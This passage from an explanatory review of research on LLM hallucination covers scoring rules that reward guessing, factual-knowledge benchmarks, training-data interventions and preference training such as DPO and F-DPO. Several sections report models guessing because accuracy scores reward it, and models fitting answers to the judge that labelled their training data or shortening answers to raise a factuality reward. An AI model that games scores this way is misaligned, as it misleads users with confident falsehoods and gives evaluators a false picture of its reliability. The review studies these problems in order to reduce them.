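| 200 questions from LongFact, on 38 topics | 28.6–38.6% | 30.3–44.4% |
| 200 questions from LongForm, based on web pages | 20.1–33.4% | 4.4–8.5% |

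They conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. All six models did so on the biographies and LongForm, but three had higher recall than precision on LongFact. The models also covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list, so plain recall may make a reader's loss look larger than it is.

Answer length explains part of the difference in recall and precision between models. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer, twice as many as the smaller Llama, and had the highest recall and the lowest precision. But GPT-4o-mini came within two points of Gemini's recall with about 38 claims, and had the highest precision. A comparison of two methods should also report the number of claims, because a method may raise precision just by shortening answers.

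### Right, wrong and declined answers

A short factual question usually calls for one claim, so a model gets it right, gets it wrong or declines to answer. Accuracy normally means the share of all questions that the model gets right, which corresponds to recall. The share of attempted questions that it gets right corresponds to precision. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) combine these two shares into an F1 score in *SimpleQA Verified*, a test of 1,000 questions. They selected the questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA after finding that it had wrong labels, repeated questions and an uneven mix of topics.

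Many tests report only accuracy, which rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model A answers when it has the correct answer and otherwise declines. Model B is the same except that it guesses whenever A would decline. Some of the guesses will be right and the wrong ones lose no points, so B scores higher even though it makes more false statements.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any real credit for "I don't know". Even WildBench can reward guessing, because its ten-point scale gives 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors but 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user solve the problem, which could include an honest "I don't know".

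Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. The last three rows follow from the first three:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right, among attempted questions | 43.5% | 21.1% |
| F1 | 23.4% | 20.9% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 points | −56.2 points |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. F1 ranks GPT-5-mini higher but still rewards weak guesses. Answering a question the model would otherwise have declined raises its F1 whenever the chance of being right is more than half its current F1. For GPT-5-mini, any guess with more than a 12% chance of being right would raise the score.

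A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

The expected score from answering is greater than zero when p is greater than L / (1 + L), so answering is worthwhile only above that level of confidence. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. To discourage answers with less than an 80% chance of being right, a test would need a penalty of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

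The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. As Kalai and colleagues point out, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. They suggest stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline when it isn't. When they told both OpenAI models that there was no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had therefore scored lower before because it declined more, not because it knew less. Answering nearly all of the questions it had declined added only 5.8 percentage points of right answers, along with 55.9 points of wrong ones.

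They also tested a simple remedy on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice, and if it then judged the two answers inconsistent, it declined. The published scores imply these changes:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

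The remedy lowers accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it improves all four scores when each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. The trade-off varies widely between models. GPT-5 lost about one right answer for every four wrong ones it avoided, while Gemini 3 Pro lost one for every two.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful remedy. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from these scores, since Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different scoring rules. They also acknowledge that their proposal has limits, since people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, and an answer such as "I would guess 1837" doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories.

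Some tests measure calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. This measure cannot replace a count of wrong answers, because a model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

### Current frontier models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. By accuracy alone, Fable 5.1 comes first. The published figures imply the following breakdown, with rounding:

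| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point, and lower if the penalty is larger.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not fully right, including those where the model declined to answer. It can be high even when few answers are false. A model that got 90% of questions right, got 8% wrong and declined 2%, for example, would have a rate of 80%. The rate is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and works out at about 69% for Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

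Models have improved quickly on this test. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero. Scores have since risen to 54, which understates the progress because the newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Scores on the public and private questions are nearly identical, so models are unlikely to have done well by learning the published answers.

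Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions answered without search. Mythos 5.1 declined less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, lists 60.1% of the earlier Mythos Preview's answers to a set of hard questions as right and 12.9% as unsure, which leaves 27% wrong.

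### Measuring fluency

None of these scores measures how well a model writes. As Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, note, older language models often produced obvious nonsense, whereas the false statements of current models are usually fluent. Fluency therefore needs its own measure, and a common one is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

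If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Text with lower perplexity is more predictable and often reads more naturally, but a sentence repeated over and over is also very predictable. Common falsehoods can also be more predictable than rare truths. In the earlier invented example, "Elton John" had a probability of 0.10 and "Elvis Crespo" 0.02, so correcting the answer would raise the perplexity without making the sentence less fluent. Perplexity also depends on the model that assigns the probabilities. An altered model may assign a high probability to its own odd phrasing, so researchers need to score its output with a separate model that stays the same throughout.

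Repetition, one sign of poor fluency, can be measured as the share of four-word sequences that appeared earlier in the text. If a model writes "The singer was born in New York" twice in a row, 4 of the 11 sequences are repeats, or 36%. This measure catches a model stuck in a loop, but not one that keeps restating a point in different words. It also penalises necessary repetition, such as the name of a drug in medical instructions. Longer texts have more room for repetition, so a hallucination-reduction method that shortens answers may seem to improve fluency even when the sentences are no better.

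BLEU and ROUGE, two older measures, count how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text written by a person. A fluent answer that uses different words can score badly, and a false answer can score well if only a name is wrong. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* warns that these measures fail to capture factual consistency.

People can judge naturalness and coherence directly, by rating each text or choosing the better of two, but their ratings can mix style with truth. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a method that makes a model admit uncertainty might appear to make its writing worse. Language models can rate many more texts at lower cost, but they have biases too. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these models sometimes mark long wrong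 answers as correct. Asking about fluency and truth separately helps, as does comparing texts of similar length without revealing which method produced them.

Many studies of hallucination remedies avoid these difficulties by using exact-match tests, in which a program compares the model's answer with a stored one. If the stored answer is "Elvis Crespo", a strict rule gives full marks to a model that writes only the name, but may give none to one that writes "The singer is Elvis Crespo". A looser rule that accepts the name anywhere in the output gives the same score to a clear sentence and to the name repeated fifty times. Multiple-choice tests reveal even less about fluency, because the model may not have to write a sentence at all. A model can therefore keep its full score on such a test even if a remedy has left it unable to write a coherent paragraph.

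## Does changing the training data weaken false associations?

Models learn spurious associations from their training text, so developers can try to weaken these associations by changing that text. They can remove false statements, cut back facts or passages that appear too often, repeat facts that appear too rarely, or rewrite facts so that a model cannot predict the answer just from which words occur together. For the Elton John error, they could delete any text that wrongly gives him a New York birthplace, delete some of the many articles about him, repeat the few about Elvis Crespo, or rewrite Crespo's biography so that his name and "New York" no longer simply appear side by side.

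### Why removing false text is not enough

Most of the text behind the Elton John error is true. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) illustrates how true text can lead to an error, using invented counts in which "Canada" occurs 246 times with "Toronto" and 19 times with "Ottawa". A model that relies on these counts will name Toronto as Canada's capital even if no document contains that claim. The overshadowing experiments also produced errors from text that contained no false statements.

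Kang and Choi then looked for this pattern in real errors. They had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, complete factual statements, and they counted words in its training data, the Pile. In 38% of the errors, GPT-J's answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. For example, it gave Tim Mitchell's birthplace as London, which appears with his name in 246 documents, instead of Detroit, which appears with it in 19. The share reached 95% for the rarest facts, partly because when the right answer almost never appears with the subject, nearly any common wrong answer will appear with it more often. Co-occurrence could therefore explain 38% of the errors, but it may have caused fewer.

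Other errors come from facts that are too rare to learn. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for pretrained models that holds even if every training statement is true. Leaving aside two correction terms, they show that

share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements the model would misjudge

A model cannot work out a person's birthday from their name, so it can only memorise it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Deleting false text from the training data does not prevent these errors.

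Models can also learn falsehoods after developers have cleaned the training text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model writes its own answers and an algorithm rewards the ones that reach the right result. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models memorized false facts they had written while working toward those answers, and that they remembered a falsehood just as strongly when they had retracted it later in the same text.

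### Removing duplicates and look-alikes

Web pages often repeat text from other pages. *Merlin* (2026) reports duplication rates of 6.7% for C4 and 18.6% for RealNews, two collections of training text. It also describes earlier research in which removing exact repeats cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), careful deduplication often improves a model's overall performance.

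Deduplication targets copied wording, however. A common fact can appear in a thousand differently worded articles, and deduplication will keep them all, even though they all strengthen the association with Elton John. Deduplication may also make a rare fact rarer. If the only source for Crespo's birthplace is a biography that appears on three websites, removing two of the copies leaves the fact in the training data only once.

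Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *KSHSeek*, went further and removed examples that resembled one another across unrelated subjects. They combined four sets of questions, on science, finance, trivia and basketball. For each science question, a program searched the other three sets for the examples that shared the most words with it, using two scores, one of which gave more weight to unusual words. The program then deleted about 0.5% of each of those three sets, chosen from the examples that came up most often or scored highest. The researchers fine-tuned existing GPT-2 models, meaning they continued their training, on the remaining examples.

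The largest model, with 774 million parameters, produced 6.5% fewer hallucinations of the targeted kind. These are wrong answers containing words that are missing from the supplied passage but common in the similar examples. The model's answers to science questions also matched the correct ones slightly better. The smallest model, with 124 million parameters, benefited little. The hallucination count relies on the same kind of similarity scores as the deletion, so it is not an independent check. On unrelated questions, the number of answers that shared any word with the correct one fell from 1,118 to 1,090 for the large model but rose for the two smaller ones, so the drop looks more like noise than a consistent harm.

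### Filtering out common facts during fine-tuning

Kang and Choi took a more direct approach by removing facts from a fine-tuning set for GPT-J. They scored each fact by how strongly its subject and answer were associated in the Pile, then removed the highest-scoring 10%, 30% or 50%. For comparison, they removed the same number of facts at random.

When half the facts were removed, GPT-J learned the rare facts in the original set better from the filtered set than from a randomly reduced one, but it learned the common facts less well. Part of this loss arose because the filtered set no longer contained those facts. Removing more facts made the loss on common facts much larger and barely increased the gain on rare ones. On facts that Kang and Choi had held back for testing, filtering and random removal did about equally well, whether the facts were common or rare. The model had memorised some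 rare facts, but it was no better at resisting the associations it had learned in pretraining.

Kang and Choi's results also show how useful those associations are. A program that picks the answer that appears most often with the subject, choosing only from answers to the same type of question, gets about 60% of the facts right, which is as good as GPT-J under the same restriction. A model that ignored co-occurrence completely would need another way to find many of these answers.

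*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) found that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on little-known facts made them significantly less accurate than fine-tuning on well-known ones, even when all of the facts had appeared in pretraining. The paper proves that training on little-known facts can lead a model to ignore the subject's name and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has stored the right one. If a model has stored little about a person, the name does not help it predict the answer, so training increases its reliance on the general wording of the question. Filtering well-known facts out of a fine-tuning set could therefore strengthen the kind of association the filter was meant to weaken.

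### Giving up some facts to learn more of the others

Facts also compete for space during pretraining. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) starts from the limit on how much information a model can store. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly two bits per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. GPT2-Small, with 110 million parameters, could therefore store about 220 million bits. If the training text contains more than a model can hold, it has to leave some facts out. Ye and colleagues show that the model then gets fewer facts right than it has room for.

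An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can store 1,000 bits, and each fact takes 10 bits because it picks out one answer from 1,024. The model could store 100 facts in full. If the text contains 200, it could instead use 5 bits for each and narrow every answer down to 32 candidates. Guessing among them would give about 6 right answers instead of 100. Training doesn't favour storing 100 facts in full, because it minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, and this loss totals 1,000 bits in both cases.

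The problem gets worse when some facts appear far more often than others. Suppose that 10,000 training statements cover 100 facts, and that a model has room for all of them but stores a fact only if it appears at least 50 times. If the second most common fact appears half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on, the most common fact appears about 1,928 times and the least common about 19 times. Only 38 facts appear often enough for the model to store. If every fact appeared 100 times, the model could store them all.

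Ye and colleagues use the training loss alone to decide which text to keep, so nobody has to count how often each fact appears. A low loss means the model already predicts a fact well, so more copies of it add little. A loss that stays high means the model is failing to learn the fact. According to the lay summary of *Cram Less to Fit More*, the method skips facts that take up space without being learnable and emphasizes rarer, learnable facts more. The aim is to reduce the number of facts in the training text and even out their frequencies.

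On partly synthetic data with facts that are hard to guess, the method raised accuracy to the limit set by the model's capacity. Ye and colleagues then used it to train GPT2-Small from scratch on Wikipedia text with annotated facts. The model memorised 1.3 times as many facts about entities such as people and places as it did with standard training, and about as many as a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full text. The gain is less impressive than this comparison suggests, because the larger model also memorised only about 30% more facts than the small one did with standard training, despite being over ten times its size. The larger model must have used most of its extra capacity for something else, or not used it at all.

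Pruning drops the facts the model was failing to learn. A user asking about one of them would probably have got a wrong answer anyway, but after pruning the model has almost no chance of getting it right. It may still answer confidently from a common association, which a count of memorised facts does not capture. A larger model could learn some of the facts that a small one has to skip, so a developer would have to repeat the selection for each model size.

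Ordinary text in the training data can keep a model from learning facts, just as other facts can. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 synthetic biographies with educational web pages. When biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mix, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of them. At 20%, this was true even after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy began to rise when biographies made up more than 30% of the mix.

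Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity stores whatever reduces the loss most for the space it takes, so it doesn't learn a fact that makes up too little of the training mix. If three quarters of the biographies are discarded but their total share of the mix stays the same, each remaining one appears four times as often. Discarding some at random therefore helped the model memorise more biographies in total. Adding versions that state the same facts more compactly also helped, and neither change harmed the model's general abilities. Random selection is easy, but it is as likely to discard important facts as trivial ones.

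### Repeating some of the examples

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether deliberate repetition reduces hallucinations. They started from an earlier theorem about facts that a model can only memorise. Leaving out terms that are negligible for large datasets, it states that

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration

Miscalibration here is the gap between the probabilities the model gives to statements and how often those statements occur. Repeating some training examples makes the model overconfident about them, which increases miscalibration and lowers the minimum hallucination rate. The actual rate could still stay high, so Miao and Kearns ran experiments to test whether it fell.

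The first experiments used a very simple model that predicts each entry in a list of film facts from the entry before it. Repeating about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Repeating all the examples equally had no effect, so the benefit came from repeating some examples more than others.

They then fine-tuned larger models on synthetic biographies. In the clearest case, about 28% of the facts appeared only once. Two thirds of the way through training, they began repeating 5% of the examples ten times each. The share of false statements in biographies written by T5-Small, a small model from Google, fell by about 40%. Its recall, measured by accuracy on prompts asking for a particular fact, stayed roughly the same, whereas the recall of a model trained without the repetition kept improving slowly.

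The 40% figure is a poor guide to current chatbots because T5 uses one part of its network to read the input and another to write the output, while most chatbots, like GPT-2, use a single part for both. In the two GPT-2 models that Miao and Kearns tested, repeating examples late in training increased hallucinations. Repeating them at the start reduced hallucinations by 8–10%, and doing both had little or no effect.

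Miao and Kearns think that repetition works because the model writes more often about facts it has learned well and less often about ones it has learned poorly. If so, the model may make fewer false statements partly because it covers fewer subjects. They also warn that a model may mention the repeated facts where they don't belong. They compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one internal feature.

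The researchers chose the repeated examples at random. They expect that repeating the facts seen only once would work better but leave this to future work, so the headline result is weaker evidence for repeating rare facts than it seems.

Miao and Kearns also found fewer hallucinations when they made the training frequencies more uneven, while Ye and colleagues found that uneven frequencies waste capacity. These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. With a fixed number of training examples, a more uneven distribution has more repeats and fewer different facts. A model trained on it learns fewer facts but makes fewer false statements when it writes freely. Ye and colleagues counted how many different facts a model could recall, which favors an even distribution. More even frequencies suit a developer who wants broad coverage, but one who mainly wants fewer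 false statements might accept narrower coverage.

### Rewriting facts so that co-occurrence does not give the answer

Changing how often facts appear still leaves the subject and the answer side by side in most sentences. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) tested a different way of writing the facts. Narrative text states a fact directly, for example that the capital of France is Paris. Referencing text might instead give London, Paris and Rome the colors red, green and blue, then say that the capital of France is the green one. All three cities appear with France equally often, so the model can't learn the answer just from which words appear together and has to connect France to green and green to Paris.

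The researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts in both styles. Copperton, for example, was the capital of Andoria and famous for its lion. To check what the models had learned, they calculated two ratios, shown here for France:

comparison ratio = P("Paris" after "The capital city of France is") / P("London" after the same words)

negation ratio = P("Paris" after "The capital city of France is") / P("Paris" after "The capital city of France is not")

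A model that knows the fact should have high values for both. After training on narrative text, the comparison ratio was high but the negation ratio was close to 1. The models produced the city's name almost as readily when the sentence said it was *not* the capital, even though the training text had stated each fact in ten different ways. The word "not" had as little effect as "never" did in the prompt about Elton John and *The Lion King*. After training on referencing text, both ratios were high.

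Llama 3 8B got these percentages of questions right after the two kinds of training:

| Type of question | Narrative text | Referencing text |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed: which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Indirect: which of two cities' animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two-step: which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

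A developer who tested only simple questions would have seen no difference. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered 35.0% of the two-step questions correctly after training on narrative text and 91.2% after training on referencing text.

The gains were smaller with real facts that had recently been added to Wikipedia. Referencing text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on questions that needed several facts from 61.3% to 74.6%, while its accuracy on simple questions fell slightly, from 98.5% to 97.8%. These experiments also tested how well models learn new facts, which is not quite the same as overcoming an old association. The model had no competing associations from earlier training when it learned that Copperton is the capital of Andoria, but it would have many for Elvis Crespo.

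Later research found that new text can also create false associations. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes how a model that has just learned a fact may bring it up in unrelated contexts. Using 1,320 unusual texts, the researchers could predict the strength of this effect from the probability the model had assigned to the key word before learning the text. Two methods reduced the effect by 50–95% while still allowing the model to learn the new information. One adds text that introduces a surprising idea in smaller steps, and the other discards some of the parameter updates.

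Rewritten versions of a fact also use up model capacity. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) gave a model the same facts as biographies and as question-and-answer pairs. When capacity was limited, the two formats competed for it, and the model learned nearly all of the question-and-answer pairs at the expense of the biographies. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) likewise find signs that extra structured data helps with individual facts only if the model has enough capacity to keep them. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with compact rewriting, by contrast, the main obstacle was that each fact appeared too rarely in the training mix.

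### Resetting part of the model

*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* also describes a method that leaves the text unchanged. A transformer processes text in a series of layers. To find out where the models had stored what they learned, the researchers reset the parameters in some layers to their values before fine-tuning and tested the models again. Simple answers learned from narrative text depended mainly on the middle layers, while answers that needed reasoning depended on the lowest third.

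They used this difference in a method called active forgetting:

1. Fine-tune the whole model on the narrative text.
2. Return the upper two thirds of the layers to their earlier values, which removes much of the co-occurrence pattern but keeps what the lower layers have learned.
3. Fine-tune the whole model on the same text again.

By the end of the first pass, the model can predict the text so well from co-occurrence that the loss cannot fall further, and learning stops. The reset raises the loss again, so the lower layers continue to learn.

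With Llama 3 8B, this raised accuracy on the invented two-step questions from 38.8% to 51.2% and on multiple choice from 58.2% to 71.3%. Accuracy on simple questions stayed at 100%. Training only the lower layers from the start did not produce these gains, probably because those layers then learned the co-occurrence pattern.

Active forgetting produced much smaller gains than referencing text, but it does not require anyone to rewrite the facts. Its main drawback is that it requires a second round of training. The reset also erases anything else the upper layers learned in the first round, including any useful changes in style, and the second round has to restore it. The researchers measured the effect on questions, so we can infer little about fluency in longer text. A developer also can't use the method in the same form when pretraining a model from scratch, because the upper layers have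 no earlier learned values to return to.

### From small experiments to web-scale training

The gains from these methods shrink as the text becomes more realistic. For Llama 3 8B, these were the improvements on questions that combine several facts, in percentage points:

| Training text | Referencing text | Active forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Invented countries, cities and animals | +53.7 | +12.4 |
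| Recent facts from Wikipedia | +13.3 | +4.9 |
| Full Wikipedia articles | Not tested | +2.1 |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the pattern is discouraging. The synthetic text repeats a few kinds of fact in a few sentence forms, whereas a real article mixes facts with opinions, background and passing remarks, and may only imply some of its facts. The 2024 paper does not settle how to rewrite such text automatically. It suggests that another language model might have to do it, but that model could introduce errors. In the France example, referencing text also needs four sentences to convey what narrative text says in one, so pretraining on it would take considerably more compute.

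Finding the text to remove also takes a lot of computation. Comparing every document with every other is manageable for fine-tuning sets of a few thousand examples, but a billion web pages would need about 500 million billion comparisons. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore recommend their pruning method for fine-tuning rather than pretraining. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, identifies the computation required as the main obstacle to deduplicating trillions of tokens, and describes the methods developers use at that scale as an engineering compromise.

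Developers usually reduce such costs by trying a mix of data on a small model first. Gu and colleagues' results show how this can lead them to discard useful text, since a small model may learn nothing from a set of facts that a larger one would learn well.

Aggressive pruning also removes good text. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes a very small test in which a program ranked 37 pieces of text by how likely they were to be unwanted machine-generated material and removed the highest-ranked first. The researchers then trained a small model on the remaining text and asked it about eight invented facts. The model's recall stayed at the highest level the test could measure until the program had removed more text than was contaminated, and then it fell. Pruning never improved recall, because the unwanted text had not stopped the model from learning the facts.

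## Can a trained model be changed so that it prefers the faithful answer?

Most developers start from a model that has already learned false associations, and retraining it from scratch on altered text is expensive. They can instead train it further on pairs of true and false answers, reward it for accurate writing, rewrite single facts in its parameters, or adjust its internal signals while it writes. A selective fix for the Elton John error would make his name less likely when the prompt describes a singer born in New York, but not when the question is who composed the songs for *The Lion King*.

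### Training on pairs of true and false answers

Chatbot developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, have people or another model choose the better one, and train the chatbot to favor it. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses this objective:

margin = log [P(better answer) / P(worse answer)] − log [P₀(better answer) / P₀(worse answer)]

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

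P is the probability under the model being trained, and P₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model. σ again converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the margin grows. β determines how quickly the loss levels off.

In the earlier invented example, "Elvis Crespo" had a probability of 0.02 and "Elton John" 0.10. Training can produce a margin of ln 5, or 1.6, by raising Crespo to 0.10, by lowering Elton John to 0.02, or by lowering both names to 0.01, which makes the right answer half as likely as before. The loss is the same in all three cases because it depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities.

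Ordinary preference training can reinforce false answers because human raters tend to favor confidence and fluency. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of Australia. If raters choose an answer that praises Sydney as the country's "largest and most iconic city" over a bare "Canberra", direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the Sydney answer more likely.

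Their method, F-DPO, labels every answer as true or false. If the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is true, it swaps them. For each pair with a true better answer and a false worse one, it also subtracts a constant, λ, from the margin:

loss = −log σ(β × (margin − λ))

In ordinary DPO, the size of each correction is proportional to 1 − σ(β × margin), so corrections become small once the model clearly favors the better answer. With β at 0.1, a typical value, this factor falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.05 at a margin of 30. Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100, which would keep the factor above 0.99 at the same margin. A larger λ could add little, which fits their finding of diminishing returns above 100.

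They had GPT-4o-mini label existing preference pairs, and they added false answers that a model had made by inserting errors into true ones. After training on 45,000 pairs, they had GPT-4o-mini score new answers for accuracy. The table gives the share that scored below 5 out of 10:

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
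| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate for five of the seven models. F-DPO lowered it for six, but Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more than it had before any preference training. For Qwen2.5-14B, swapping the misordered pairs alone gave a rate of 3.6% and subtracting λ alone gave 3.2%, so each change helped on its own.

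GPT-4o-mini also labelled the training data, so the models may partly have learned to write answers that this judge rates highly. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions, which don't need a judge. On this test, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

The results on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests, were much weaker. Qwen3-8B had improved by the most percentage points on the paper's own test, but on AlpacaEval its helpfulness score fell from 8.21 to 8.00 out of 10, its share of inadequate answers rose from 4% to 6%, and its hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the training suppressed well-written answers with uncertain facts, but the model became less helpful without hallucinating less. On the paper's own test, its helpfulness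 had risen from 4.76 to 7.07, which suggests that much of its improvement there came from adapting to that kind of question.

### Pushing down likely falsehoods while teaching the truth

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, take the false answers from the model's own mistakes. They want to counter the imbalance between common and rare facts that causes overshadowing, and their method has four steps:

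1. Ask the model many questions of one type, such as what a given town is the capital of, and use beam search to collect its most probable answers.
2. Leave out the right answers and keep the 20 wrong ones that come up most often.
3. Pair the right answer to each question with five of those 20, chosen at random.
4. Train the model on the pairs with DPO and, at the same time, train it to predict the right answers in the ordinary way.

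The paper calls this "debiasing then learning", although the loss combines both parts in every training step. The ordinary training makes up for DPO's weakness by raising the right answer directly. For Qwen3-8B, the results on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, show how much this matters:

| Training | Right answers | Right answer among the 50 most probable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 37.1% |
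| DPO alone | 13.1% | 22.2% |
| Ordinary training alone | 38.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | 48.6% | 74.9% |

Training the model only to make falsehoods less likely made it worse, because many right answers became less likely too. Combining this with ordinary training added 10 points. On a second set of facts, from Wikidata, DPO alone raised accuracy from 24.0% to 38.5%, but right answers again became rarer among the top 50.

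Liu, Lv and colleagues trained the models on PopQA's questions three times over, then tested them on PopQA. The scores therefore show how well the models learned the supplied facts, but we can't tell whether the models would resist the same false answers to unfamiliar questions.

Qwen3-4B also lost some general ability. Its score barely changed on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but fell from 83.6% to 81.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 71.8% to 66.1% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The paper reports no noticeable decline overall, which understates the drop on BBH. Standard fine-tuning reduced the GSM8K score far more, to 0.5%.

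Liu, Lv and colleagues argue against making rare facts more common in the corpus, because this could introduce new biases and suppress other knowledge. The concern is reasonable, but the result they cite does not support it. They report that ordinary training alone lowered the average probability Qwen3-4B gave to right answers about Wikidata facts from 4.4% to 2.6%. That average covers only the questions for which the right answer was among the top 50, and the share of such questions rose from 67% to 79%. The model probably found the newly included answers hard, which would lower the average without any loss of knowledge. Accuracy rose from 20.7% to 37.4% in the same experiment.

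They also recommend applying the method before a model becomes a chatbot, when its knowledge is supposedly easier to change. The advantage was small. Accuracy on PopQA rose by 24.6 points for the base version of Qwen3-4B and 22.5 points for the chat version.

### Rewarding accurate long answers

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so labelling the whole answer true or false loses information. Reinforcement learning can use a finer score, but the model then learns to do whatever raises that score. A reward for precision alone would be higher for the shortened biography with eight correct claims than for the original with fourteen.

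*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) therefore rewards detail as well as precision. A model could still score well by adding true but irrelevant statements, so the paper also rewards relevance to the question. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards both precision and recall, using a checklist of facts that the original model already states correctly. This encourages the model to include what it knows without pushing it to invent the rest. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) replaces a general reward for detail with a list of key points for each question.

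These additions address a problem reported in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where the model tended to shorten its long answers as it was trained to hallucinate less.

### How learning new facts damages old ones

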